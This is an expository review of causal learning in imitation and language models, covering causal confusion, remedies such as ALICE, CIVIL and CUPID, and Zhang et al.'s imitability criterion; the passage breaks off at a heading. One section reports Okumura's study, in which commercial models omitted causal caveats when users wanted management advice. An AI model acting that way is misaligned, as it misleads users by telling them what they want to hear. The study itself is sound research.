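In 2018, Judea Pearl argued that a system which only optimises some property of its observed data, without reference to the world outside it, can learn associations but not the effects of actions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that passive data can come from experiments, as when someone reads a paper about an experiment they did not perform. They argue that a passive learner can acquire the strategy "experiment first, then pursue the goal", provided it can intervene once deployed.

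The argument starts with demonstrations on many systems, each with different causal links between its variables. In each demonstration, the expert sets every variable in turn, observes what changes, and then uses the results to reach a goal. Because the experiments follow a fixed sequence of actions, a behavioural clone can copy them even on an unfamiliar system, which gives it all the evidence it needs to infer the links. In principle, it can then choose the best action, but in practice it has to respond correctly to results that never occurred in training.

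This expert initially knows no more than the imitator, and its choices depend only on what the records contain, so the hidden confounding in the siren example does not arise. An expert who already knew the causal structure would skip the experiments, and the imitator would have none to copy.

The simplest experiment used five variables, A to E, with new links between them in every episode. The expert made five interventions, each setting one variable to 4 or −4, and was then told which variable to maximise. The training data covered 1,277 causal diagrams, and D didn't affect E in any of them, even indirectly. In the test, the strongest influence on E came through D, and the clone still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones significantly more often than they matched any of four simpler rules, such as repeating the intervention that had produced the highest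 value or choosing the variable most correlated with the goal variable.

Lampinen and colleagues then removed the experimental phase from both training and testing, or replaced it with one in which the clone only watched the variables. Performance fell sharply in both cases, though less when the clone could watch. So the passive data had taught the clone how to look for causes, but it had to intervene to find them in a new system. Such a clone could learn to test an unfamiliar button by pressing it and watching the lamp, but it could not work out whether the button worked if it had only records of someone else pressing it whenever the lamp lit.

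The strategy also depended on varied training. With 428 diagrams instead of 1,277, the clone generalised less well, and with 195 it did poorly. It coped better with a change in the form of the relationships, earning over 75 per cent of the optimal reward when trained on linear systems and tested on nonlinear ones. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The clone learned to test each of those once and ignore the rest, even for combinations it had never seen. These are small, artificial systems. An earlier study by Eliza Kosoy and colleagues also found that behavioural cloning did badly on a different causal learning task.

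In a richer environment, the clone saw images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. Each episode had one hidden "correct" feature, and picking the object that was unique in that feature earned a reward. In three experimental trials, the expert could use a magic wand to make an object unique in one feature and check whether it earned the reward. In the final trial there was no wand, and each object was unique in a different feature. During training, the clone also had to predict sentences explaining the results, such as that the correct feature was shape. It then succeeded with combinations of features that were absent from training. It also handled a harder version in which, for all three features, changing one object made a *different* object unique. In training, at most two features had worked this way. Clones that did not predict explanations learned much less well.

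Explanations mattered even more when the training data were perfectly confounded. The rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards fitted a rule based on any of the three features equally well. In the test, a different object was unique in each feature. Clones that had learned to predict explanations about one feature, such as shape, tended to choose the object that was unique in that feature. The training data could not have corrected an explanation that named the wrong feature.

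Lampinen and colleagues also tried a text version on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four complete games in which the correct feature was always one of the same two. The model then played a game in which the third feature was correct. It could solve these games only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. When the final trial had a fourth object, it still did far better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

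But the result was fragile. The researchers had picked the best of ten candidate prompts by testing them on 20 games with the two familiar features. When the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer, performance dropped sharply in games where texture was the unfamiliar feature. The experiment mattered in 2023 because it showed that next-word prediction could be enough for a model to pick up an experimental strategy from a prompt. It is weak evidence about the limits of current models, which are far more capable and usually learn from interaction as well.

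### Whether current models treat chosen actions as randomised

A direct test would give a model two versions of the same records, one in which a coin toss decided each action and one in which an informed person chose it. In the button and lamp example, the model should conclude from the coin-toss version that the button works, and withhold judgement on the other version. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of this kind on current language models.

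Much of the recent work lets models choose their own interventions, including several 2026 benchmarks that *ACED-Bench* (2026) cites. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to find out which of four objects switched on a machine. When two objects were needed together, GPT-5 identified both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials, while DeepSeek's chat model did so in one. People who watched somebody else's tests identified the objects less often than the people who had chosen those tests (45 against 69 per cent). The study did not test language models as watchers.

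Other studies test parts of the problem. *Relational Learning as World Modeling* (2026) gave a model 64 examples of actions on a database and their consequences, then asked it to predict the result of another action. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.664 with the true examples and 0.041 when the actions were shuffled, so it was using the link between each action and its consequence. This comparison can't show whether the model would notice a hidden circumstance that had caused both the action and the consequence. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) tests whether language models identify confounders and adjust for them, but it includes the confounders as variables in the data.

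Xun (2026) found in *Evidence-Type Competition* that confounded records can override experimental ones even when the interventions are clearly labelled. Xun trained small language models on artificial systems and tested them on 50 of these systems in which raising X increased Y but a hidden variable made the two negatively correlated. The models had to predict Y for different settings of X.

| Records given to the model | Correct direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
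|---|---|---|---|
| Passive observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Doubling the number of interventions in the mixed records did not help, but deleting the observations did. The problem persisted in a model with 0.93 billion parameters. The figure of 41 makes the results look somewhat better than they are, because every effect in training was positive and the models had partly learned to predict positive effects. On textbook problems with negative effects, the model trained on interventions alone got the direction wrong in 24 of 27 cases. But when Xun retrained the models on effects of both signs and tested them on similar systems, the model trained only on interventions recovered about three quarters of the true effect on average, while the one trained on mixed records recovered none. These are small, purpose-built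 models, so the result may not apply to commercial ones.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) is the closest study of commercial models. Okumura gave two Claude models, GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro six scenarios about organisations that chose to adopt AI and what happened to them. In one scenario, firms that adopted AI agents held fewer meetings, but they may have adopted the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as a confounder or reverse causation.

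Between 92 and 100 per cent of each model's responses were cautious when the prompt asked for an academic examination of the causal relationships, but between 7 and 18 per cent were when it asked for management advice based on the same facts. Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, which asked openly how the firm should judge the evidence. In the other five, where the user wanted a recommendation or a way to present one, only 1 of 200 responses was cautious. Asking the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" raised the cautious share to between 73 and 100 per cent.

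The models could evidently recognise the problem but rarely mentioned it when giving advice. The size of the contrast is harder to interpret because the academic prompt explicitly asked for causal scrutiny. One of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.7, also graded all the responses, although its grades agreed with Okumura's in 90 per cent of a sample of 50. None of the scenarios used a lottery to decide which firms adopted AI, so the study cannot show whether the models would have drawn a different conclusion if one had.

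## Learners that mistake the effects of an action for its causes

A record of a person beside a lamp does not show whether the person's press turns on the lamp or responds to it. This matters even for a learner that only copies the person, because an action's effects can predict it as well as its causes do. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two neural networks of the same design learn to drive from the same recordings. The first receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the second can drive. The first fails because it has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only when the car is already braking.

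Causal confusion is a policy's reliance on features that accompany the expert's actions but do not cause them. A cloned policy with this problem typically performs worse when it receives more information. If the misleading feature reveals the expert's previous action, researchers also call this the copycat problem. In driving, a dashboard light can reveal that action directly, but the policy can also infer it from the car's speed or a few past video frames.

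### Two errors in a hundred steps

Suppose a recorded drive lasts 100 steps. A pedestrian is in the road from step 41 to step 60, and the driver brakes on exactly those steps. The dashboard light shows whether the driver braked on the previous step.

| Pedestrian in the road | Light | Steps | Driver's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Off | 79 | Drives on |
| Yes | Off | 1 | Brakes |
| Yes | On | 19 | Brakes |
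| No | On | 1 | Drives on |

A clone that repeats the previous action predicts 98 per cent of the recorded actions correctly, because it is wrong only at steps 41 and 61, when the braking starts and ends. But when it drives, it starts without braking, so the light stays off and it never brakes, even during the 20 steps when the pedestrian is in the road. If something made it brake once, it would keep braking indefinitely.

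Another clone might ignore the light and watch the road, but misread five images in every hundred. It would make about five errors on the recorded drive, so a test on held-out recordings would rank it below the copier. It would still make about five errors on the road, because misreading one image does not change what the next one shows.

### Adding the previous action to the input

De Haan and colleagues tested this in five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One clone received the expert's previous action as an extra number or as a symbol on the screen. A comparison clone received random noise instead of the number, or the unaltered image. The demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning, not people.

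All the clones predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. The rewards of clones trained without the previous action as an input approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while clones given that input needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the clone given the previous action predicted the expert's actions better than the other clone but scored lower when it played.

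De Haan and colleagues also reproduce driving results from Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained two networks in a simulator based on the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both networks received an overhead view of the scene, and one also received the car's recent positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
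| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with history predicted the recordings better and drove worse on every measure, though the number of collisions varied a lot. Causal confusion would produce this pattern, but the comparison does not show which part of the history made the network drive worse.

Similar results hold for human demonstrators. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded people playing 15 Atari games for 1,160 minutes in total and trained clones with and without a symbol for the previous action. The symbol lowered the clone's average score in all 15 games, for example from 8,646 to 3,597 in Qbert.

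### Finding the causes by trial

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose working out which features the expert responds to and ignoring the rest. Each of the n features may or may not be a cause, so there are 2ⁿ candidate sets of causes. For the pedestrian and the light there are four: both features, the pedestrian alone, the light alone, or neither.

Training a separate policy for each set would take too long, so one network learns the policies for all of them. For each training example, the procedure draws a set at random and blanks out the features outside it. The network receives the remaining features, along with a list identifying them, and learns to predict the expert's action. It can then act using any set, such as the pedestrian alone.

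The next step is to choose among the sets, which the learner can do in two ways:

- **Trial runs.** The learner acts on one set of features for a whole episode and records the total reward. After each episode, it fits a linear regression that predicts reward from which features were in use, and it tries promising sets more often. At the end, it keeps the set with the highest predicted reward.
- **Expert queries.** The learner collects states by acting on randomly chosen sets, and picks out the states where the policies for different sets disagree most. It asks the expert what to do there and keeps the set whose policy best fits the answers.

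In the driving example, the most useful time to query the expert is when the pedestrian is in the road and the light is off. A policy that responds to the pedestrian would brake, while one that responds to the light would not, so a single answer from the expert rules one of them out.

The regression keeps the number of trials manageable because it has only 15 numbers to estimate, while Hopper's 14 features allow 16,384 sets. However, it assumes that each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount of reward, regardless of which other features are in the set.

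Statistical tests on the recordings alone could not separate the real causes of the expert's actions from irrelevant features. A common test checks whether a feature still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, each of the three features carried between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's action on its own, but less than 0.03 bits after this adjustment. The test would have rejected the two real causes along with the irrelevant feature. The current state adds little information because the previous state and action almost completely determine it.

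After tens of trial episodes on MountainCar and Hopper, the method performed nearly as well as a clone that never saw the previous action, and it picked the correct features. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy until another network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, did about as well on Hopper but needed about 1,500 episodes. Querying the expert also helped, and took far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

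The method was less reliable with images. De Haan and colleagues had to compress each Atari screen into 30 or 50 features, which reduced performance somewhat. Trial runs improved the scores in all three games, but expert queries did not work. The method also depends on features that separate causes from irrelevant information. When the researchers replaced MountainCar's three features with mixtures of them, the average reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with queries. Trial runs are also risky outside a simulator, because a car testing whether to rely on its brake light will sometimes fail to brake.

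### Confounding or covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues accept that these clones fail but dispute the explanation. De Haan and colleagues describe the previous state and action as a confounder, because they influence both the features that the expert uses and those that the expert ignores. Spencer and colleagues reply that the previous state and action are in the recordings, so nothing is hidden. By Pearl's definition, the state and the action are unconfounded if

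P(action | state) = P(action | do(state)).

The 100-step drive satisfies this. If someone switched the light on or off by hand, the driver would still brake exactly when there was a pedestrian, which is the same pattern each row of the table records. A learner that counts actions separately in each row therefore learns to brake for pedestrians and ignore the light. In the siren example the clone cannot do this, because the recordings have no column for the siren.

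More generally, cloning succeeds if the learner sees everything relevant, has unlimited data covering every situation, and uses a model that can represent the expert's policy. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the failures come from limited data or an inadequate model. On their account, the problem is covariate shift driven by feedback. The learner comes to rely on a feature that predicts most of the expert's actions, and its remaining errors fall on the rare steps where the action changes. Its own actions then feed back into that feature and make those rare situations common. In the example, the driver meets a pedestrian with the light off once in 100 steps, while the copier does so 20 times.

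To test their view, they trained clones on standard benchmarks with 25 expert trajectories and more thorough optimisation. On MountainCar, the average reward was −107.8 without the previous action and −105.4 with it, compared with −99.6 for the expert. So the failure de Haan's team found on this task is avoidable. Adding the previous action made little difference on most other tasks, although it lowered the average reward from 5,349 to 4,451 for a two-legged walking robot, with large variation between runs. These experiments did not include learning from images. The problem seems harder to avoid with images, since Banayeeanzade and colleagues tuned their clones' settings on the human Atari data and still found a drop in every game.

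Spencer and colleagues are right that the tests contain no hidden confounder. But full coverage is a demanding condition, and the original brake-light example can violate it. If the light comes on at the same instant as the brakes, the two rows of the table with one step each disappear. "Brake for pedestrians" and "brake when the light is on" then fit every record equally well, and more ordinary driving can't distinguish them. Someone has to intervene to create a case where there is a pedestrian but no light, or a light but no pedestrian, for example by disconnecting the bulb or letting the clone drive. The causal description is useful here because it specifies what to change.

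Both sides agree about cases where a confounder really is hidden. Spencer and colleagues grant that a clone would then do badly even with unlimited data. The remedy of de Haan and colleagues would not be enough in the siren example, however, because it only chooses among recorded features. (Information that only the expert has can also make a learner repeat its previous action, by a different route.)

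The two diagnoses lead to different remedies. If the clone is using the wrong feature, the obvious step is to remove it. But a previous action is sometimes useful, for instance to keep a robot's movements smooth. Spencer and colleagues instead keep the inputs and change how much each recorded example counts. Their approach, ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), runs the clone in a simulator to see which states it visits. In its simplest version, each expert example gets the weight

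(how often the clone visits the state) ÷ (how often the expert visits it).

For the copier, the one recorded step with a pedestrian and no light gets a weight of 20. Failing to brake there now counts as much as 20 ordinary errors, which strongly pushes the retrained clone to respond to the pedestrian. The new clone will visit different states, so the process repeats. The method needs a simulator but no further help from the expert. If the estimated weights are accurate, the upper bound on its error grows only linearly with the length of the task.

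Reweighting cannot help in states the expert never visited, because there are no examples to weight. Spencer and colleagues say the learner then needs an expert it can query, as in DAgger. They also did not show ALICE outperforming cloning in practice, since cloning already did nearly as well as the expert on most of their benchmarks.

### Robots that need a memory

Some tasks require the learner to keep the past in its input. A robot searching drawers for a key has to remember which ones it has opened. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and skilled operators demonstrate only a small fraction of them. A robot that fumbles a few times soon has a history unlike any in its training data.

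*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that making a network learn the right variable does not necessarily solve this. In a simulated task, a robot had to enter a seven-digit password on buttons whose positions changed each time. The researchers trained its network to predict how many buttons it had pressed so far, which is what it needed to remember. The predictions became more accurate on new expert demonstrations, but in the robot's own runs their accuracy fell from 86 to 18 per cent, and the success rate fell from 56 to 19 per cent. The network had apparently learned to infer the count from cues that were reliable only when an expert was acting.

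Their alternative, Big Picture Policies (BPP), gives the robot a much shorter history. For each task, people define a key event, such as a drawer being open. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, checks the robot's camera once a second for that event. The policy then receives only the current view and the frames in which key events began. Failed grasps between events drop out, so the histories of a clumsy run and a smooth one look the same.

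The experiment compared BPP with three other policies on a real two-armed robot. One received only the current view, and another received past frames sampled at regular intervals. The third also received past frames, but was trained to predict its past actions as an additional task.

| Success rate (per cent) | BPP | Current view | Past frames | Past frames, predicting past actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
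| Search drawers for a key | 33.3 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Add two handfuls of marshmallows | 65.0 | 40.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Swap mugs in a coffee machine | 60.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 40.0 |
| Sort and restack a puzzle | 56.0 | 6.5 | 21.0 | 52.0 |
| Average | 53.6 | 14.4 | 12.8 | 31.8 |

On average, the robot did slightly worse with past frames than with no memory. In the marshmallow task, the robot with past frames sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows into the bowl when its gripper was empty, because it was continuing the demonstrated sequence regardless of what it could see.

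These results fit both accounts. In the mug task, extra demonstrations at first made the policy with past frames worse, but with enough of them it matched BPP. The problem disappeared once the data covered more histories, as Spencer's diagnosis predicts. BPP's remedy is closer to de Haan's, because it removes inputs. The two accounts are compatible because fewer inputs mean fewer distinct situations, so the same demonstrations cover a larger share of them.

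BPP requires people to decide what counts as a key event. Each check by the vision-language model also took three to five seconds, which was sometimes too slow in the mug task. If the model mistook an empty-handed drop for a successful one, the robot could signal too early that it had finished.

### Demonstrators who show what matters

A demonstrator usually knows which features matter and can point them out. Suppose that in every demonstration a bowl stands 10 cm to the left of the cup that the robot should grasp. If c and b are the positions of the cup and the bowl in centimetres, the robot could reach for

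w × c + (1 − w) × (b + 10).

In the demonstrations, b + 10 always equals c, so any value of w gives the right action. If someone then moves the bowl by 30 cm, a robot with w = 0.5 misses the cup by 15 cm. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version for linear policies.

In their method, the teacher sticks small markers on important objects and names others aloud while demonstrating. Software then blacks out everything in the camera images except those objects. From the masked images, the robot learns to imitate the actions and to estimate the markers' positions. A second network then learns to extract the same features from the full images, so the robot can work without markers or spoken instructions.

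In one simulated task, a robot had to pick up a red block. In the demonstrations, the block was always on the left or right of the table. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded when the block was in the middle, while five other methods succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. Some of this advantage may have come from extra data, because CIVIL's image network also trained on scenes without demonstrations, in which the block's position was random and labelled.

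The method also did better than two alternatives in four tasks on a real robot arm, with 10 or 20 demonstrations per task. In one task, the robot had to press a button that was always in front of a yellow cup during training but not during testing.

Giving such cues takes time that the teacher could spend on more demonstrations. To test whether this was worthwhile, Dai and colleagues had ten people teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, for five minutes with cues and five minutes without. They managed about nine demonstrations with cues and eleven without. The researchers then trained robots on the number of demonstrations that would fit into seven minutes, which was 13 with cues or 15 without. The robot trained with cues was significantly more successful. However, eight of the ten teachers had worked with robots before.

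Eye movements can provide similar information without any effort from the demonstrator. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tracked their players' gaze and turned it into a map of where each person looked around the time of each frame. During training, the clone's loss is

imitation error + λ × difference between the network's activity map and the gaze map,

where λ sets how much the gaze counts. This encourages the network to respond to the parts of the image that the player looked at. It does not need gaze data when it plays.

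Across the 15 games, gaze training raised scores by 13.0 per cent on average over plain cloning, and by 27.1 per cent when the screen showed the previous action. OREO, a method that hides random objects from the learner during training and uses no gaze data, raised scores by 13.0 and 11.3 per cent in the same two settings. In simulated driving, gaze training improved on cloning by 8.2 per cent on familiar routes and 8.5 per cent in new weather and lighting.

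Training with gaze data only partly reduced the harm from the added symbol. In 11 of the 15 games, the gaze-trained clone still scored below a plain clone trained without the symbol. The method also assumes that people don't look at irrelevant things, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge is not always true. They also did not design it for policies that infer the previous action from a sequence of frames. A player can ignore a symbol that stays in one place on the screen, but a car's movement between frames is visible in the same places that a good driver watches.

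### Removing misleading demonstrations

Another approach keeps the images unchanged but changes which demonstrations the robot learns from. In *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm had to take a particular book from a shelf. If the book stood alone, the robot was supposed to pull it out horizontally. If another book lay on top, the robot had to pull it out vertically so that the upper book would not fall. The background colour was irrelevant but correlated with the method.

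| Target book | Background | Demonstrations | Correct pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | White | 60 | Horizontal |
| Under another book | White | 20 | Vertical |
| Under another book | Dark | 40 | Vertical |

Three quarters of the demonstrations with a white background showed a horizontal pull. In tests with that background, the trained robot succeeded only 44 per cent of the time, often pulling horizontally even though there was a book on top. This is the same kind of confusion as mistaking a brake light for a cause of braking, although the background is not an effect of the action.

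CUPID starts from 25 trial runs of the trained robot, each marked as a success or a failure. For each demonstration, it estimates how giving that demonstration slightly more weight in training would have changed the probability of the robot's actions in those runs. A demonstration's score rises if the extra weight would have made the actions in successful runs more likely, and falls if it would have made the actions in failed runs more likely. Agia and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the data, which included many of the horizontal pulls against white, and retrained the robot. Its success rate rose to 84 per cent.

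Simpler ways of choosing demonstrations did worse. One method trained a classifier to tell successful runs from failed ones, but the classifier appeared to treat the stacked book, which was visible when the robot failed, as the cause of failure. Another method kept the most consistent demonstrations. This favoured the horizontal pulls and brought almost no improvement.

The rates of 44 and 84 per cent each come from 25 runs (11 and 21 successes), so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The method also requires letting a flawed policy act, as did the trial runs of de Haan's team. It also relied on the 20 demonstrations of a stacked book against white. Without them, the background and the stacked book would have coincided perfectly, and any selection of demonstrations would have fitted both rules.

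## When an expert who sees more can be imitated

The remedies for causal confusion use only what was recorded, so they cannot help when the expert relied on something unrecorded, such as the siren. But missing information does not always matter. Suppose the sirens come from a radio play, and the driver brakes for them out of habit. They sound in 20 per cent of moments, and braking is correct in 10 per cent of moments, independently of the radio. The driver then acts correctly with probability 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. A clone that brakes at random 20 per cent of the time also acts correctly with probability 0.74.

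Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim's *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) shows how to tell harmless gaps in the records from harmful ones when the task involves a single decision. Its main result, first presented in 2020, is a test that needs only the causal diagram.

### A perfect copy that earns half the reward

Their opening example is a fuller version of the case with the drone and the tail light. The learner has to decide whether a car should accelerate (X). The footage shows the speeds and positions of this car and the one in front (Z), but not the front car's tail light (L). Every variable is 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive-or, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. Z and a hidden variable U are independent fair coins, and

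- L = Z ⊕ U
- X = Z ⊕ (not L)
- Y (reward) = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L.

This produces four equally likely cases.

| Z | L | Driver's action X | Reward Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The driver accelerates exactly when Z and L are equal, and always earns 1. But in the footage, the driver accelerates half the time for either value of Z. A clone that reproduces these frequencies perfectly earns 0.5 on average. No other policy based on Z does better, because the light is equally likely to be on or off whatever Z is.

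### Imitable and identifiable

A policy here may use only recorded variables that the action does not affect. Replacing the expert's equation with a policy π is written do(π). The expert's performance is imitable if the learner can compute from the records a policy that satisfies

P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every model that fits the diagram. The right-hand side is the distribution of rewards that the expert earns.

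Imitability differs from identifiability, which here concerns whether P(y | do(π)) can be determined for every policy the learner might consider. If the records leave out the reward, these probabilities are not identifiable, but the expert may still be imitable. Suppose a caretaker chooses a heating level at random, the level affects a room's temperature, and comfort depends only on the temperature. A clone that chooses each level as often as the caretaker did produces the same distribution of temperatures, and therefore of comfort, even if nobody knows how comfortable any temperature is.

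The opposite can also happen. Let U be a hidden fair coin that the expert sees, and let

- X = U
- W = X, except for a random error one time in ten
- Y = 1 if W = U, and 0 otherwise.

The expert earns 0.9 on average. An imitator cannot see U, so W matches it only half the time under any policy. If the records include W and Y, a formula explained below shows that every policy earns 0.5. The learner can therefore work out exactly how well each policy would do, and that none of them matches the expert. (Zhang and colleagues' version has no random error, but its records then lack combinations of X and W that the formula needs.)

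### The π-backdoor criterion

Zhang and colleagues first prove the familiar result that cloning matches the expert if the imitator has all the expert's inputs and there is no hidden confounder, although this condition is stricter than necessary.

Their general test is the π-backdoor criterion. A set of variables Z satisfies it if

- the policy is allowed to use every variable in Z, and
- Z d-separates the action from the reward after all arrows leaving the action have been deleted.

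Deleting those arrows removes the action's own effects, which are the same whoever acts. The remaining paths, called backdoor paths, enter the action through its causes. The theorem is that the expert is imitable if and only if some set satisfies the criterion. The imitating policy is then P(x | z), which ordinary supervised learning can estimate.

Cloning fails in the tail-light example because the path action ← light → reward is open and the footage contains no variable that could close it. If the light did not affect the reward, conditioning on the speeds and positions would close every backdoor path, and cloning would work.

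The right inputs for a clone may include something the expert never looked at. Suppose a frost warning on the dashboard comes on in 90 per cent of icy moments and never otherwise. The driver slows exactly when the warning is on, and slowing is correct only on ice. The records show whether there was ice but not whether the warning was on. A clone that slows in 90 per cent of icy moments, and never otherwise, is right as often as the driver in both icy and dry conditions.

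*Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) shows that one d-separation test can replace trying every set of inputs. The test uses the set of all permitted variables that affect the action or the reward, directly or through other variables. If this set fails the test, every other set fails too.

### Why the test is exact

The proof that the criterion is sufficient starts from the expert's rewards:

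P(y) = Σ P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over all values of x and z. When Z closes every backdoor path, seeing the action and setting it have the same consequences for a given z, so P(y | x, z) = P(y | do(x), z). The rewards of a policy π are then given by the same sum with π(x | z) in place of P(x | z). Choosing π(x | z) = P(x | z) makes the two sums equal. The learner never has to know P(y | do(x), z), only that it is the same for both, which is why the reward can be missing from the records.

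For the other direction, Zhang and colleagues show that if no set passes, some model that fits the diagram defeats every policy. A small case uses two hidden fair coins, A and B, and one recorded variable, Z:

- X = A
- Z = A ⊕ B
- Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ B.

Success means Y = 0. When the expert acts, each coin appears twice in Y and cancels out, so the expert always succeeds. An imitator replaces the first equation, which leaves Y = X ⊕ A. Because B is a fair coin, Z gives no information about A, so any rule for choosing X succeeds half the time, whether or not it uses Z. In the diagram, ignoring Z leaves open a path from the action through A and Z to the reward, while using Z closes that path but opens another through A, Z and B. The general proof constructs a model of this kind for any diagram that fails the test.

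### When an extra input does harm

It may seem safest to give the clone every recorded variable. Zhang and colleagues ran a computer search for a model in which this would be as harmful as possible. In the result, L is the hidden tail light, U is the weather, and W is whether a car in the next lane brakes. L and U are each 1 with probability 0.62, independently of each other, and

- X = L
- W = 1 if L and U are both 1, and 0 otherwise
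- Y = X ⊕ U.

The driver does not see the weather variable and earns 0.47 on average.

| Average reward | When W = 0 | When W = 1 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.76 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Clone that ignores W | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Clone that uses W | 0.47 | 0 | 0.29 |

The light and the weather are independent overall, but they cannot both be 1 when W is 0, so the driver's action is linked to the weather in those moments. The clone that uses W then takes each action as often as the driver does, but its action is not linked to the weather because it sees neither the light nor the weather. It also copies the driver's failures when W is 1. In d-separation terms, two arrows meet at W, so conditioning on it opens the path action ← light → W ← weather → reward.

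W is still useful. Someone who knew the reward function would choose X = 0 when W is 1 and X = 1 otherwise, which earns 0.76. Copying the expert's frequencies for each value of W causes the harm.

The highway experiment used this model with real driving speeds from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Z was now the speed of the front car and X the speed of the car behind it. The researchers measured the distance between each imitator's reward distribution and the expert's by adding up the absolute differences in probability, which gives 0 for identical distributions and at most 2. The distance was 0.0018 when the imitator's only input was the front car's speed, and 0.2937 when it also used the neighbouring car's braking.

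Only the speeds were real; the light, the weather, the neighbour's braking and the reward came from the artificial model. The search had selected that model because it would make the extra input harmful. The experiment therefore shows how much harm an extra input can do, but not how often this happens on real roads.

### Using the recorded probabilities as well

An expert who fails the test may still be practically imitable, meaning that some policy matches the expert in every model that fits both the diagram and the recorded probabilities. Those probabilities often rule out the models in which the imitator would fail.

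Zhang and colleagues' example has three independent hidden variables. U_X and U_Y are 1 with probability 0.9, and U_W is 1 with probability 0.1. The recorded variables are

- X = U_X ⊕ U_Y
- W = X ⊕ U_W
- Y = W ⊕ U_Y.

U_Y affects both the action and the reward, and no recorded variable closes that path. But the action affects the reward only through W, and nothing hidden affects both the action and W. In this situation, the effect of the action follows from Pearl's front-door formula:

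P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) Σ_x′ P(y | w, x′) P(x′).

The inner sum gives the effect of W on the reward. When W is 0, the recorded success rate is 0.988 if X was 0 and 0.5 if X was 1. The expert set X to 0 in 82 per cent of cases and to 1 in the other 18 per cent, so setting W to 0 would succeed with probability 0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.1 for setting W to 1.

The outer sum adds the effect of the action on W. Since W equals X nine times out of ten, always choosing X = 0 succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The expert's success rate is the same, so this is an imitating policy even though the expert does not always choose X = 0. A clone that copies the expert's action frequencies of 82 and 18 per cent succeeds only 70 per cent of the time.

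Always choosing X = 1 would succeed with probability 0.18. An imitator that mixes the two actions can match any expert whose success probability is between 0.18 and 0.82, but none outside that range. For instance, if U_X were 1 with probability 0.7, the expert would succeed 66 per cent of the time, and the imitator would match this by choosing X = 0 in 75 per cent of cases. When Zhang and colleagues drew 100,000 models of this form at random, about half were practically imitable. In those, plain cloning missed the expert's reward distribution by only 0.0147 on average, so it does much less damage in a typical model than in one designed to make it fail.

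The calculation used a recorded reward, which imitators usually lack. They may instead have a surrogate, a set of recorded variables through which the action has all of its effect on the reward. For example, if a company's prices affect its profit only through sales, a pricing policy that reproduces the distribution of sales also reproduces the distribution of profit. The learner then looks for a policy π that satisfies P(s | do(π)) = P(s), where S is the surrogate.

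Sometimes the effect on the surrogate is identifiable only for policies that ignore certain inputs. Zhang and colleagues call a surrogate together with such a restricted set of policies an instrument, which is unrelated to an instrumental variable. Their algorithm searches for instruments and tries to solve the equation for each. Any policy it returns is guaranteed to match the expert, but a matching policy may exist even if the algorithm finds none.

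The researchers tested the approach with W replaced by an MNIST picture of a handwritten 0 or 1. Summing over all pictures is impractical, so they trained neural networks to reproduce the recorded data in a simulated model with the same diagram, then trained the policy inside the simulation. This is valid because an identifiable quantity has the same value in every model that fits the diagram and the data. The resulting policy came within 0.0634 of the expert's reward distribution, compared with 0.1900 for plain cloning. They discarded three of the 16 runs because the picture-generating network had failed.

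### Causes that matter only in some situations

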